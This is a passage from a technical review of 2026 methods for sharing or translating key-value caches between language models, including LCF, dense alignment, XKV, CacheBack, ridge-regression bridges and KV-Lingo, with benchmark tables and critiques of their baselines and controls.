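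| | Fuser size | MMLU-Redux | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | – | 34.91 | 39.91 | 39.20 | 16.17 |
| C2C, released fuser | 956 MB | 42.54 | 54.00 | 50.80 | 19.57 |
| LCF, nine layers | 13 MB | 45.65 | 54.70 | 51.40 | 21.45 |
| LCF, all layers | 39 MB | 45.17 | 56.09 | 52.60 | 22.57 |
| LCF, all layers, $z$ of 256 numbers | 107 MB | 47.53 | 57.65 | 51.80 | 22.87 |
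| At least one model correct alone | – | 48.90 | 54.43 | 55.40 | 20.95 |

The 13-megabyte fuser clearly beat C2C on MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro. Its leads on the other two tests were small enough to be due to chance. On OpenBookQA, it answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly.

Some of LCF's lead may come from its shorter training. LCF trained for 300 steps and the released C2C fuser for 1,929. Rossi and colleagues call the comparison conservative because C2C trained for longer, but C2C's accuracy falls after about 300 steps. In the original C2C experiments, it fell by 1.4 points on MMLU-Redux, which is nearly half of the nine-layer fuser's lead on that test.

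The results show that C2C's fuser is much larger than it needs to be, but they are weaker evidence about what the sender contributes. The last row of the table counts a question as correct if either model answers it correctly alone. The largest LCF fuser in the table exceeds that score on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, so it does more than help the receiver choose between the two models' answers. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that it could be combining the models' knowledge or changing how the receiver decides. They did not run a mismatched-cache control or test a copy of the receiver as the sender, the condition that produced most of C2C's gain.

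### A summary the size of one token

LCF still needs matching tokens. Its extension, LCF-X, replaces the matching sender token with a summary of everything the sender has read. It divides the sender's text into spans, such as paragraphs. In each layer and KV group, a learned query attends to the tokens of one span and averages their keys and values. A second learned query then combines the spans into a single key and a single value. LCF-X pairs that summary with every token in the receiver's cache. The rest of the fuser is unchanged.

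In Qwen3-0.6B, the summary contains

$$28 \times 8 \times 2 \times 128 = 57{,}344$$

numbers, exactly as many as the cache holds for one token. Five paragraphs must therefore fit into the space of a single cached token, and then pass through the 128 numbers of $z$ in each layer along with the receiver's own keys and values.

Rossi and colleagues tested LCF-X on HotpotQA questions that require one fact from each of two paragraphs. The sender and receiver each read five paragraphs, including one of the two needed for the answer. Both models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so this experiment involved no translation between different models. The researchers trained the bridge on about 70,000 HotpotQA questions and used both models unchanged in the text baseline.

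In the table, exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 is also given as a percentage. The last column is the reported time to the end of the answer minus the reported time to its first token.

| | F1 | Exact match | Time to first token | Time to write the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.48 | 1.37 | 11 ms | 118 ms |
| Receiver's five paragraphs | 24.62 | 14.48 | 14 ms | 90 ms |
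| All ten paragraphs | 29.98 | 16.77 | 18 ms | 99 ms |
| Text message, up to 50 tokens | 30.81 | 18.83 | 250 ms | 92 ms |
| Text message, up to 200 tokens | 32.66 | 20.53 | 410 ms | 92 ms |
| LCF-X | 35.13 | 25.28 | 48 ms | 46 ms |

In the paper's headline comparison against the longest text messages, LCF-X started answering 8.5 times sooner and scored 23% higher on exact match, a gain of 4.75 percentage points.

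However, LCF-X also beat a receiver that read all ten paragraphs, by 8.5 points on exact match. A one-token summary of five paragraphs can't contain more evidence than the paragraphs themselves, so training on the task must explain at least part of this lead. The timings support this, because the same model took half as long to write its answer with LCF-X as with text, which suggests its answers were about half as long. HotpotQA's reference answers are usually a few words, and exact match gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

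The researchers also changed the number of spans they divided the sender's text into, from about four to about 23, and F1 varied by only 0.32 points. They take this as evidence that LCF-X doesn't depend on the paragraph boundaries used in training, but a receiver that made little use of the summary would produce the same result. Rossi and colleagues say they cannot fully separate transfer from adaptation to the task. They did not test the trained receiver with summaries of the wrong paragraphs, which would help to separate the two.

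### Dense alignment: two networks for every KV group

Chen and colleagues published their method, dense alignment, in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. The bridge translates every token in the sender's cache into the receiver's format, and the receiver attends to the result along with its own prompt. The sender's and receiver's prompts can therefore differ completely.

The bridge first removes the sender's rotary encoding from the keys. It then assigns each receiver KV group one sender group from a layer at about the same relative depth. If the receiver has eight groups per layer and the sender has four, each sender group serves two receiver groups. If the sender has more groups than the receiver, the extra ones go unused.

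Each receiver group has one network for keys and another for values. A network takes one vector $z$ from the sender and computes

$$T(z) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard nonlinear function. The first matrix expands 128 numbers to 2,048 and the second reduces them to 128 again. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales each group's result, and the bridge finally applies the receiver's rotary encoding to the keys.

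With its two matrices and two bias vectors, one network has

$$2 \times 128 \times 2{,}048 + 2{,}048 + 128 = 526{,}464$$

weights. A receiver such as Qwen3-4B has 288 groups with two networks each, so the bridge has about 303 million weights, or 606 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is closer to C2C's fuser than to LCF's. Because each network sees only one key or value at a time, it can't combine information that the sender spreads over several groups.

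Training has two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the bridge learns to reproduce the receiver's cache from the sender's by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{l,g}\Big(\big\lVert \tilde K^{(l,g)} - K^{(l,g)}\big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert \tilde V^{(l,g)} - V^{(l,g)}\big\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $l$ and $g$ number the layers and groups, and the tilde marks the translated keys and values. This phase takes 30,000 steps on general instructions and responses. In the second phase, of 2,000 steps, the bridge learns to make the receiver produce correct solutions to questions from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and the algebra part of MATH. The receiver wrote these solutions itself beforehand, with the correct answer in view. During this phase it sees the question half the time and has to rely on the cache the other half.

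### How many groups the receiver needs

Chen and colleagues chose to translate the whole cache because of an experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B. One copy read a question and passed its cache to the other, with all but a selected number of the 288 groups set to zero.

To select the groups, the researchers switched off about 5% of the sender's 1,152 query heads at random and measured accuracy on 100 questions, repeating this with 200 random selections of heads. They fitted a linear model to estimate how much each head mattered, and added up the estimates for the four heads in each group. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

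| Does the receiver see the question? | Groups kept | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 selected | 88.3 | 87.3 | 69.9 |
| Yes | 10 random | 88.4 | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| Yes | 50 selected | 87.6 | 86.2 | 57.7 |
| Yes | 50 random | 60.5 | 58.3 | 48.4 |
| Yes | All 288 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 69.8 |
| No | 250 selected | 83.4 | 90.4 | 68.6 |
| No | All 288 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 69.4 |

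When the receiver could see the question, keeping 10 of the 288 groups worked nearly as well as keeping them all. Otherwise, accuracy stayed low with up to 150 groups and recovered only when the sender kept many more.

Ten random groups did as well as the 10 in the first result, so that result doesn't mean those 10 carry the useful content. The receiver could read the question and probably solved it without much help. Accuracy was far lower with 50 random groups than with 10, so an incomplete cache can also do harm.

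The second result shows that a receiver without the question depends on the cache, but the number of groups it needs is uncertain. The researchers ranked 1,152 heads using only 200 measurements, and they caution that the curve does not show the smallest sufficient cache. With a better ranking, the sender might be able to drop more of the cache.

### Answering without the question

The main tests cover all six ordered pairs among Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. When the receiver didn't see the question, dense alignment beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 comparisons. Text won the other three, all on MATH-500. The next table shows results with Qwen3-4B as the receiver. One of the senders, Mistral-7B, is from another model family. Accuracy is in per cent.

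| Sender and channel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Redux | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text | 27.98 | 69.40 | 23.74 | 25.18 | 22.94 | 23.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, dense alignment | 91.36 | 81.60 | 93.60 | 77.06 | 64.57 | 90.00 |
| Mistral-7B, text | 62.24 | 34.60 | 75.43 | 61.47 | 51.77 | 74.60 |
| Mistral-7B, dense alignment | 64.97 | 54.40 | 77.13 | 55.74 | 41.01 | 73.00 |
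| None; receiver sees the question | 82.40 | 44.20 | 89.20 | 65.00 | 47.70 | 88.00 |

Dense alignment clearly conveys content. The receiver answered 91% of maths problems correctly when given only an instruction to respond. It couldn't have guessed those answers, so the numbers in the problems must have reached it through the cache. Chen and colleagues report no mismatched-cache control, but testing the receiver without the problem text serves much of the same purpose.

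The count of 33 wins is less informative because the text baseline for the Qwen3 pairs was very weak. On the four multiple-choice tests, which account for 24 of the wins, text scored 19% to 28% for every pair, about the same as guessing. Yet on ARC-Challenge, the same Qwen3-4B receiver scored 75% with messages from Mistral-7B and 24% with messages from Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B is unlikely to be that much better at these questions, so the cause was probably how the researchers requested or delivered the messages. With the Mistral sender, where the text baseline worked, dense alignment beat text on the three tests related to its training questions and lost on the other three.

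The sender could also have forwarded the question, which averaged under 200 tokens. The last row shows approximately what the receiver would then have scored. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, dense alignment scored higher than that on every test, by as much as 37 points on MATH-500, though again with training that the receiver alone did not have. With Mistral-7B as the sender, it scored higher than forwarding only on MATH-500.

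When both models saw the question, dense alignment scored higher than text on GSM8K, MATH-500, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA for all six Qwen3 pairs. Text scored higher on MMLU-Redux for all six and on MedQA for five. The size of the sender made little difference to dense alignment. With the 4B receiver, GSM8K accuracy was 90.4% with Mistral-7B as the sender, 91.8% with Qwen3-8B and 91.1% with Qwen3-14B. On MedQA, replacing the 8B sender with the 14B one raised the text score from 66.5% to 69.9% but lowered the dense alignment score from 66.3% to 63.0%. If the receiver were drawing on the sender's knowledge, a larger sender should have helped most on a knowledge test like MedQA.

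The second training phase is a more likely source of these shared-context gains, since it trained the bridge to elicit the receiver's own correct solutions. It also shortened the receiver's answers. With the 8B sender, the 4B receiver's answers averaged 405 tokens, down from 994 when it worked alone. The shorter answers reduced computation. Chen and colleagues estimate 8 trillion operations per question, compared with 34 trillion for text. Their estimate leaves out the bridge, which would add only about 0.1 trillion for a 184-token question.

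### Two senders and one question

Chen and colleagues tested three agents on HotpotQA. Two senders, both copies of one model, read their documents before anyone asked a question. Each sender had one of the two paragraphs that contained the evidence, while the receiver had only irrelevant paragraphs. The bridge translated the two caches separately, joined them end to end, and numbered their positions consecutively before applying the receiver's rotary encoding.

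The text baseline forwarded both senders' paragraphs in full, each labelled with the agent's name. In another condition, the receiver got all the paragraphs directly. The table gives exact match and F1 in per cent.

| Senders → receiver | Text, whole paragraphs | Dense alignment | Receiver reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B | 23.84 / 30.45 | 55.97 / 70.15 | 35.88 / 47.32 |
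| Qwen3-14B → Qwen3-4B | 23.84 / 30.45 | 39.08 / 53.92 | 35.88 / 47.32 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 47.53 / 61.53 | 57.84 / 71.86 | 53.49 / 68.10 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the advantage depends partly on how the receiver takes in the evidence, not only on whether it has it. A simpler explanation is that they trained the bridge on about 20,000 HotpotQA questions, while the receiver in the other two conditions had no such training. That receiver was also sensitive to how the evidence was presented. The 4B model's exact-match scores differ by 12 points between the first and last columns, which give it the same evidence in different layouts.

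A fairer test would train the receiver, or a small adapter, to answer from the forwarded text. The experiment also has no condition without a message, so it is unclear how many questions the receiver could answer from its own knowledge. The drop from 56% to 39% with larger senders suggests that translation quality matters more than the sender's ability.

### XKV: the receiver's tokens query a shared memory

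LCF-X's summary doesn't depend on what the receiver has read, and every receiver token gets the same summary. LCF-X also assumes that the two models have the same number of layers and KV groups. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix all three problems with a bridge called XKV.

XKV first condenses both models' caches. In each layer and KV group, a learned query $q$ assigns a weight $a_n$ to every token $n$ and averages the keys and values under these weights:

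$$a_n = \operatorname{softmax}_n\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad p^K = \sum_n a_n k_n, \qquad p^V = \sum_n a_n v_n.$$

Each group has one to three such queries. If the models have different numbers of layers, a learned matrix maps the sender's layers to the receiver's. XKV then combines the two models' summaries into one vector for each receiver layer, and these vectors exchange information through attention. When Qwen3-0.6B is the receiver, this joint memory has 28 vectors regardless of prompt length.

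Next, XKV computes a query from the key and value of each token in the receiver's cache, and uses what it retrieves from this memory to change that key and value. In the film example, the director's name could retrieve a birthplace while other words retrieve something else or almost nothing. The output matrices start at zero, so before training the receiver behaves as if it had no message.

Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B in all nine combinations of sender and receiver. Both models in a pair received the question, and each received half of the evidence. LCF-X cannot connect models of different shapes, so they extended it. The table gives averages over the nine pairs, as accuracy for QASC and StrategyQA and as F1 for the other datasets.

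| Test | Text | LCF-X, extended | XKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPES (apply a background passage to a situation) | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue (combine facts from two paragraphs) | 16.9 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
| QASC (combine two science facts) | 76.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 63.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Average | 48.9 | 49.8 | 52.4 |

Text remains ahead only on QASC, by 0.27 points. XKV has 4.55 million weights, compared with 19.03 million for LCF-X. A complete exchange took an average of 168 milliseconds with XKV, 228 with LCF-X and 1,140 with text.

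In the text baseline, an untrained sender wrote a message to an untrained receiver. This baseline seems weaker than the one Rossi and colleagues used. With two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, text reached an F1 of 27.1 on HotpotQA in this study and 32.7 in the LCF-X experiment, although the two studies may have prompted the models differently.

These results don't establish how much XKV conveys, because Liu and colleagues report neither a mismatched-cache control nor the receiver's score without a message. The HotpotQA results for individual pairs are a reason to want both. The three scores in each cell are for the Qwen, Gemma and Llama senders, in that order.

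| Receiver | F1 with text | F1 with XKV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 / 25.7 / 32.9 | 40.7 / 41.0 / 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 34.0 / 33.1 / 41.5 | 34.7 / 34.4 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 / 44.5 / 52.0 | 55.0 / 55.1 / 55.7 |

Using the Llama sender instead of the Qwen one raised F1 by 6 to 8 points with text, but the choice of sender changed F1 by less than one point with XKV. Perhaps all three senders store the paragraphs equally well and differ only in how well they write. Or the trained bridge may help the receiver in a way that hardly depends on the sender's cache. Passing the cache from a different question would distinguish between these explanations.

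The researchers did test two other parts of the design. Forming the memory from the sender's cache alone lowered the average score on three tests by 0.46 points, and giving all receiver tokens the same memory lowered it by 0.83. These small differences are weak evidence that either part is needed, because the researchers ran each experiment once and results for individual model pairs varied much more. For the two Llama copies on ROPES, giving all tokens the same memory raised F1 from 56.8 to 63.4.

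### CacheBack: the question selects what to send

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) examines how combined caches can be too long for the receiver, a problem that better translation would not solve. Three agents might divide 120,000 tokens of documents among themselves so that no single model has to read them all, but if each passes on its full cache, the receiver still ends up with all 120,000 tokens. In the paper's test, this left Qwen3-8B too little room to answer.

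CacheBack requires no training, and its sender and receiver are copies of one model. The sender reads its documents and produces 40 latent thoughts, as in LatentMAS. It then processes the receiver's question and records how much attention the question's tokens pay to each earlier position. Simply averaging this attention would favour positions that are slightly relevant to every word of the question over those that are highly relevant to one. CacheBack therefore multiplies the average $Q_t$ for position $t$ by a correction:

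$$S_t = Q_t\,C_t^2, \qquad C_t = 1 + \frac{\sum_s \operatorname{Var}_r(b_{s,r,t})}{\sum_s \big(\operatorname{mean}_r b_{s,r,t}\big)^2}.$$

Here $b_{s,r,t}$ is the attention from question token $r$ to position $t$ in KV group $s$. This formula for $C_t$ omits a step that smooths scores over neighbouring positions. In an example with two question tokens and one KV group, position A receives attention of 0.4 from one token and 0 from the other, while position B receives 0.25 from each. B has the higher average, 0.25 against 0.2, but $C_t$ is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.25.

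The sender keeps its first position, its 40 latent thoughts and the highest-scoring 16-token passages, up to a fixed share of all positions. The 94% in the title is the share of positions the sender leaves out when it keeps one in sixteen, not an accuracy score.

In these experiments, CacheBack sends the input vector of each selected position rather than cache entries, although the paper describes the method as filtering a KV cache. The receiver processes these vectors as a new prompt. For a word from a document, the vector is the ordinary token embedding, so the sender could send the token's number instead. Rossi and colleagues point this out and calculate that this would make messages about 75 times smaller. Apart from the 40 latent thoughts, a CacheBack message is therefore a set of short excerpts that a person could read.

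The main test used 50 questions from FanOutQA, each requiring facts from several Wikipedia articles. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every fact. In the text baseline, senders of the same size were given the question when writing their reports, which makes this baseline stronger than those in the other three papers. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three answers to each question, and the median time to a complete answer with all 50 questions running at once.

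| Model | Question only | Text | CacheBack, 1 in 16 | All positions | Time, text | Time, CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | 41 | 46 | Too long | 612 s | 131 s |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21 | 39 | 56 | 44 | 1,537 s | 244 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1 | 52 | 58 | 62 | 603 s | 193 s |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 25 | 39 | 45 | Too long | 131 s | 75 s |

The paper's headline gains of 7 to 21 points come from other compression ratios: one position in four for Qwen and Gemma, one in eight for Nemotron and one in 32 for Ministral. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for Qwen and Ministral but include it for Gemma and Nemotron. The speed advantage is clearer, because text senders take a long time to write reports, which delays the other questions in the queue.

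Rossi and colleagues also had the sender select what to send using an unrelated question, while the receiver still answered the original one. With Qwen3-8B and one position in sixteen sent, the share of required facts in the messages fell from 91% to 65%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 23%, close to the 19% that the receiver scored without a message. This shows that the receiver relied on the selected content, though the control differs from a mismatched cache because the excerpts still came from the right documents.

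A second test passed messages along a chain of four agents, each of which read a quarter of a long document. Qwen3-8B scored 54.0% when each agent's message grew by a quarter of the positions that agent had added, compared with 39.3% when the agents passed text. Accuracy was 39% when the message grew by an eighth and 45% when it grew by a sixteenth. The test had 50 questions, so much of that variation is probably chance. It also used only the benchmark's easy questions, partly because many text reports in a first run had reached their length limit.

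Because the messages consist mostly of excerpts, another useful baseline would select passages with an ordinary search method and send them as text. The comparison would show whether the sender's attention finds evidence better than a search does, and whether the 40 latent thoughts add anything. The excerpts could also be sent as plain text to a model from any other family, so only the latent thoughts would need a bridge.

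## 2026: translating a cache so that another model can continue

A service may switch models during a long conversation, either to send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, or to move to a new version. The new model normally has to prefill the whole history before it can answer. In 2026 several groups published methods that skip this step by translating the first model's cache into the second model's format.

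These bridges are meant to save time, not to add knowledge. The history exists as text that the receiver could process itself, so a perfect bridge would lead to the same answers sooner. The standard of success is therefore the receiver's score with a cache it computes itself.

### A bridge from one equation

In August 2026, Heo and colleagues at NVIDIA showed that a linear map can be enough to translate a cache between two models of the same family. They fit a separate map for each of the receiver's KV groups, using a single formula instead of step-by-step training.

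Both models first process the same $N$ tokens of ordinary text. For one of the receiver's groups, let $Y$ be a matrix with the group's keys as its rows, 128 numbers per token. Each row of $X$ holds the sender's keys for the same token, from all the groups in $k$ selected layers. With eight groups per layer and $k = 8$, a row of $X$ has 8,192 numbers. Ridge regression looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

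$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-2X^\top(Y - XW) + 2\lambda W = 0$, and therefore

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

A second matrix does the same for the values. Heo and colleagues subtract the averages of $X$ and $Y$ before solving and restore them afterwards with a constant term.

The penalty $\lambda$ is there because the sender's layers resemble one another, so very different matrices can fit almost equally well. If two columns of $X$ are identical and $Y$ equals either of them, the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1001, -1000)$ both fit perfectly, but the second pair would magnify any small difference between the columns in new text. A small penalty selects the first pair. In practice, the penalty made little difference. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, was 80.7%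 with the usual $\lambda$ of 0.01 and 80.9% with no penalty.

The researchers used 500 web passages of 1,024 tokens each and kept every fourth token, about 128,000 in all. Fitting one pair of models took 47 to 87 minutes on eight H100 processors.

They remove the rotary encoding from the keys before fitting. Suppose the unrotated keys of the two models are related by one matrix $M$ at every position. If $U_S(i)$ and $U_R(i)$ are the rotations that the sender and receiver apply at position $i$, the rotated keys are related by

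$$k^R_i = U_R(i)\, M\, U_S(i)^{-1}\, k^S_i .$$

The matrix relating the two models' rotated keys generally changes with position, so a single map fitted to rotated keys is a compromise across the positions in the fitting text. This made little difference on short prompts, where the rotated fit scored 77.7% on MMLU and the unrotated fit scored 78.1%. The rotated fit may do worse on longer prompts, where a translator trained on rotated keys had lost most of the planted facts.

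### How well one layer predicts another

Heo and colleagues chose the sender layers by measuring $R^2$, the share of the variation in the receiver's keys or values that a linear map from one sender layer explains. Layers at similar relative depth usually predicted each other best. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the best pair of layers reached 81% for keys. The table gives averages over all the receiver's layers.

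| Sender layers used | Keys explained | Values explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 8 | 79% | 65% |
| All | 85% | 76% |

With one sender layer per receiver layer, Qwen3-32B scored 26% on MMLU, which is about chance, and 0.4% on GSM8K, even though the map explained more than half of the variation in the keys. With eight sender layers per receiver layer, it scored 78% on MMLU and 91% on GSM8K.

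The maps are large. Qwen3-4B has 288 KV groups, and one 128-by-128 matrix per group for keys and another for values makes

$$288 \times 2 \times 128 \times 128 = 9{,}437{,}184$$

numbers for each sender layer used. That count applies if each receiver group draws on one sender group. In the actual method it draws on all eight groups of the layer, which brings the figure to 75.5 million. Qwen3-32B has 512 groups, so its map from eight layers of Qwen3-14B holds 1.07 billion numbers and takes up 4 gigabytes. *CacheBridge* (2026) describes a version that matches the heads of the two models and is eight times smaller, the saving one would expect from using one sender group in place of eight.

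### The larger model loses its advantage

Heo and colleagues report that four of their six pairs kept 73% to 98% of the receiver's own accuracy over five tests, but the comparison with the sender is less favourable. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from their figures. The last column lists the three GSM8K scores in the same order as the columns before it.

| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver, translated cache | Receiver, own cache | GSM8K |
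|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B → 32B | 76.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 95.0 / 91.0 / 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B → 32B | 72.8 | 67.6 | 78.2 | 91.7 / 65.5 / 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 56.1 / 14.8 / 81.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 65.6 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 81.1 / 30.9 / 84.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 65.6 | 32.4 | 76.1 | 81.1 / 2.8 / 88.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 72.2 | 30.4 | 76.1 | 84.4 / 1.4 / 88.0 |

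In all six pairs, the small model answering alone scored higher on average than the larger model continuing from the small model's translated cache. In the first four pairs, the larger model scored 0.5 to 3.7 points higher than the small one on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but it lost more than that on MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K prompts contain eight worked examples and the answers take several steps, so the loss on GSM8K could come from the longer translated text, the longer answers, or both.

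Switching to a larger model could still be worthwhile if the later questions are harder, because the receiver processes those questions itself. In a test on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about text passages, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B took turns. The shortfall relative to the 32B model using its own cache grew by only 1.7 points between the first turn and the tenth.

Moving a cache from a larger model to a smaller one would save money, but it was tested less. With a cache from the 70B model, Llama 3.1 8B kept 37% of its HellaSwag accuracy. It answered about 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

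The two worst Ministral maps did not generalize from the web text to the test questions. On HellaSwag text, their $R^2$ for keys was −3.2 and −7.8, far worse than always predicting the average key. Replacing the linear map with a network that has two hidden layers raised the share of HellaSwag accuracy retained from 59% to 96% for the 8B sender and from 68% to 92% for the 3B sender. The researchers report this fix only for HellaSwag, so it is unknown whether it would also restore accuracy on GSM8K.

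$R^2$ was a poor guide to which pairs would work, possibly because equally large errors in a key can affect the attention score differently. If the query is $(1,0)$, an error of $(0,1)$ in a key leaves the score unchanged, while an error of $(1,0)$ changes it by 1. Heo and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between the attention output from the translated cache and the output from the receiver's own cache. Over twelve evaluations, this similarity correlated with HellaSwag retention at 0.57, compared with −0.20 for $R^2$. With so few evaluations, the 95% interval around 0.57 is wide, running from about zero to 0.86. Measuring the similarity also requires fitting the map first.

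The evidence that translation is faster is stronger. At 32,768 tokens, translating the cache for Qwen3-32B took 0.28 seconds, while prefill took 6.98 seconds. At 64 tokens, translation took 14 milliseconds and prefill took 62. These timings exclude delivering the translated cache to the program that runs the receiver.

### KV-Lingo: learning from the receiver's own predictions

Ridge regression treats errors of the same size alike. KV-Lingo, which Castin, Sakamoto and colleagues published in 2026, adds a training stage that corrects the errors affecting the receiver's predictions. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, a November 2026 paper by Povilas Kvedaras and Tomas Rasymas of the web-hosting company Hostinger, describes and repeats the method.

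The first stage fits one linear map per layer by least squares. In the second, the receiver reads the start of a conversation and continues from its own cache $\mathcal{C}$, and a copy of it continues from the translated cache $\hat{\mathcal{C}}$. Both see the same continuation $y$, and training adjusts only the maps to reduce the difference between their predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{C}, y_{<t}) \,\Big\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{\mathcal{C}}, y_{<t})\Big).$$

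The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are equal. If the receiver gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with its own cache, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the translated one, the divergence is 0.23. Training to reduce this divergence is called self-distillation because the receiver is its own teacher, and it needs no correct answers. The training can be quite short. The implementation in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) fits the maps on 500 prompts, then makes three passes through its training data. It leaves the last token of the prompt untranslated.

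Kvedaras and Rasymas repeated Castin and colleagues' method with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. With the 4B model as receiver, training cut the divergence from 0.32 to 0.06. Castin and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.12 to 0.02, after more than twice as many steps. On CoQA, the receiver's F1 score with the translated cache was 0.69 in the repeat and 0.73 in the original, compared with 0.76 with its own cache. Most of the gap in the repeat came from longer answers, since 81% of the receiver's answers contained the correct one, compared with 82% when it used its own cache.

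In the other direction, a language model judge gave the 8B model's chat answers an average of 4.73 out of 10, compared with 4.77 for the 4B model working alone. As with the ridge maps, a larger receiver seems to have brought no benefit.

When a conversation switches back and forth between models, translating the whole history at every switch retranslates text that has already been through the bridge, and the errors accumulate. KV-Lingo avoids this by translating each part of the conversation once and letting each model keep the cache it already has. In the repeat, this gave an average F1 of 0.62 over five alternating turns, close to the 0.65 of models that reread everything. When the bridge translated the whole history each time, F1 had fallen to 0.28 by the fifth turn.

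Self-distillation can at best reproduce the receiver's own predictions. *BridgeKV* (2026) describes a system in which a large model processes the prompt and a small one generates the response, and it also uses the large model as a teacher. One loss keeps the bridge's translated cache close to the small model's own, and another trains the small model's predictions towards the large model's. As with C2C, any improvement in the small model may come from the large model's cache or from what the bridge learned in training.

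### Where to insert the translated layers

When two models differ in depth, a bridge may translate only some of the layers, and the position of those layers affects how well it works. Lee, Song and colleagues tested this in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (July 2026), using two copies of GPT-2, a small twelve-layer model from 2019. They trained a translator for six consecutive layers and moved this window up through the model one layer at a time. The loss was lowest when the window was in the middle and higher at both ends.

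They attribute this to two competing effects. Let $s_\ell$ be the difference that the translated cache makes to the receiver's hidden state after layer $\ell$. An error that enters early passes through many layers, each of which may enlarge it. If no layer enlarges it by more than a factor of $1 + \delta$, then for an error entering at layer $T_0$ of a model with $L$ layers,

$$\lVert s_L \rVert \le (1+\delta)^{L - T_0}\, \lVert s_{T_0} \rVert .$$

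With $\delta = 0.1$, the error can grow to 2.9 times its original size over eleven layers but only 1.6 times over five. Lee and colleagues call this propagation error.

The layers above the window can also undo part of the error, and a late window leaves fewer of them. If $T$ is the highest translated layer, the final error is

$$\lVert s_L \rVert^2 = d^2 \lVert s_T \rVert^2 + \beta^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the share of the original error that remains and $\beta$ is new error at right angles to it. Suppose the error leaves the window with size 2. If later layers halve it and add new error of size 1, the final size is 1.4. If the window ends at the last layer, nothing can reduce it and it stays at 2. The researchers call this the correction deficit.

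The first formula gives only an upper limit, and the second is Pythagoras' theorem, which holds for any network. The evidence that middle layers are best therefore comes from the GPT-2 experiment, which used two identical models, so there was no real difference to translate. The result agrees with KVComm's preference for middle layers, but Shi and colleagues built that preference into their scoring.

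For models of different families, Lee and colleagues use several translation networks, and a router selects a few of them for each token and averages their outputs. The receiver then replays the context with the translated entries in place, so it still does some of the prefill. A second loss keeps the receiver's hidden states in the layers above close to their normal values.

When Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B received caches from one another, they averaged 57.6% on three tests with a fixed set of answers, or 95% of what they scored with their own caches. On two tests that require copying an answer from a passage, their F1 averaged 121% of their own-cache score. The sender can't explain this gain, because Llama's F1 also rose from 0.44 to 0.53 when the cache came from a copy of itself. Training probably taught the bridge to elicit answers in the expected form.

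### Ninety bridges or twenty adapters

Each of these bridges works in one direction between two models, so connecting every pair of ten models in both directions would take $10 \times 9 = 90$ bridges. At the ridge maps' average size of about 6.5 gigabytes, these 90 bridges would fill nearly 600 gigabytes of storage. An eleventh model would need another 20 bridges.

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) proposed a shared format instead. Each model has one adapter that converts its cache into the shared format and another that converts it back, so ten models need twenty adapters, and an eleventh needs two more.

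An adapter is a small transformer with as many layers as its model, and each of its layers attends to the corresponding layer of the cache. The first adapter turns a token's entries from all layers into one fixed-length vector that isn't divided into layers. The second rebuilds the layers of the receiver's cache from that vector, so the method doesn't require matching the two models' layers.

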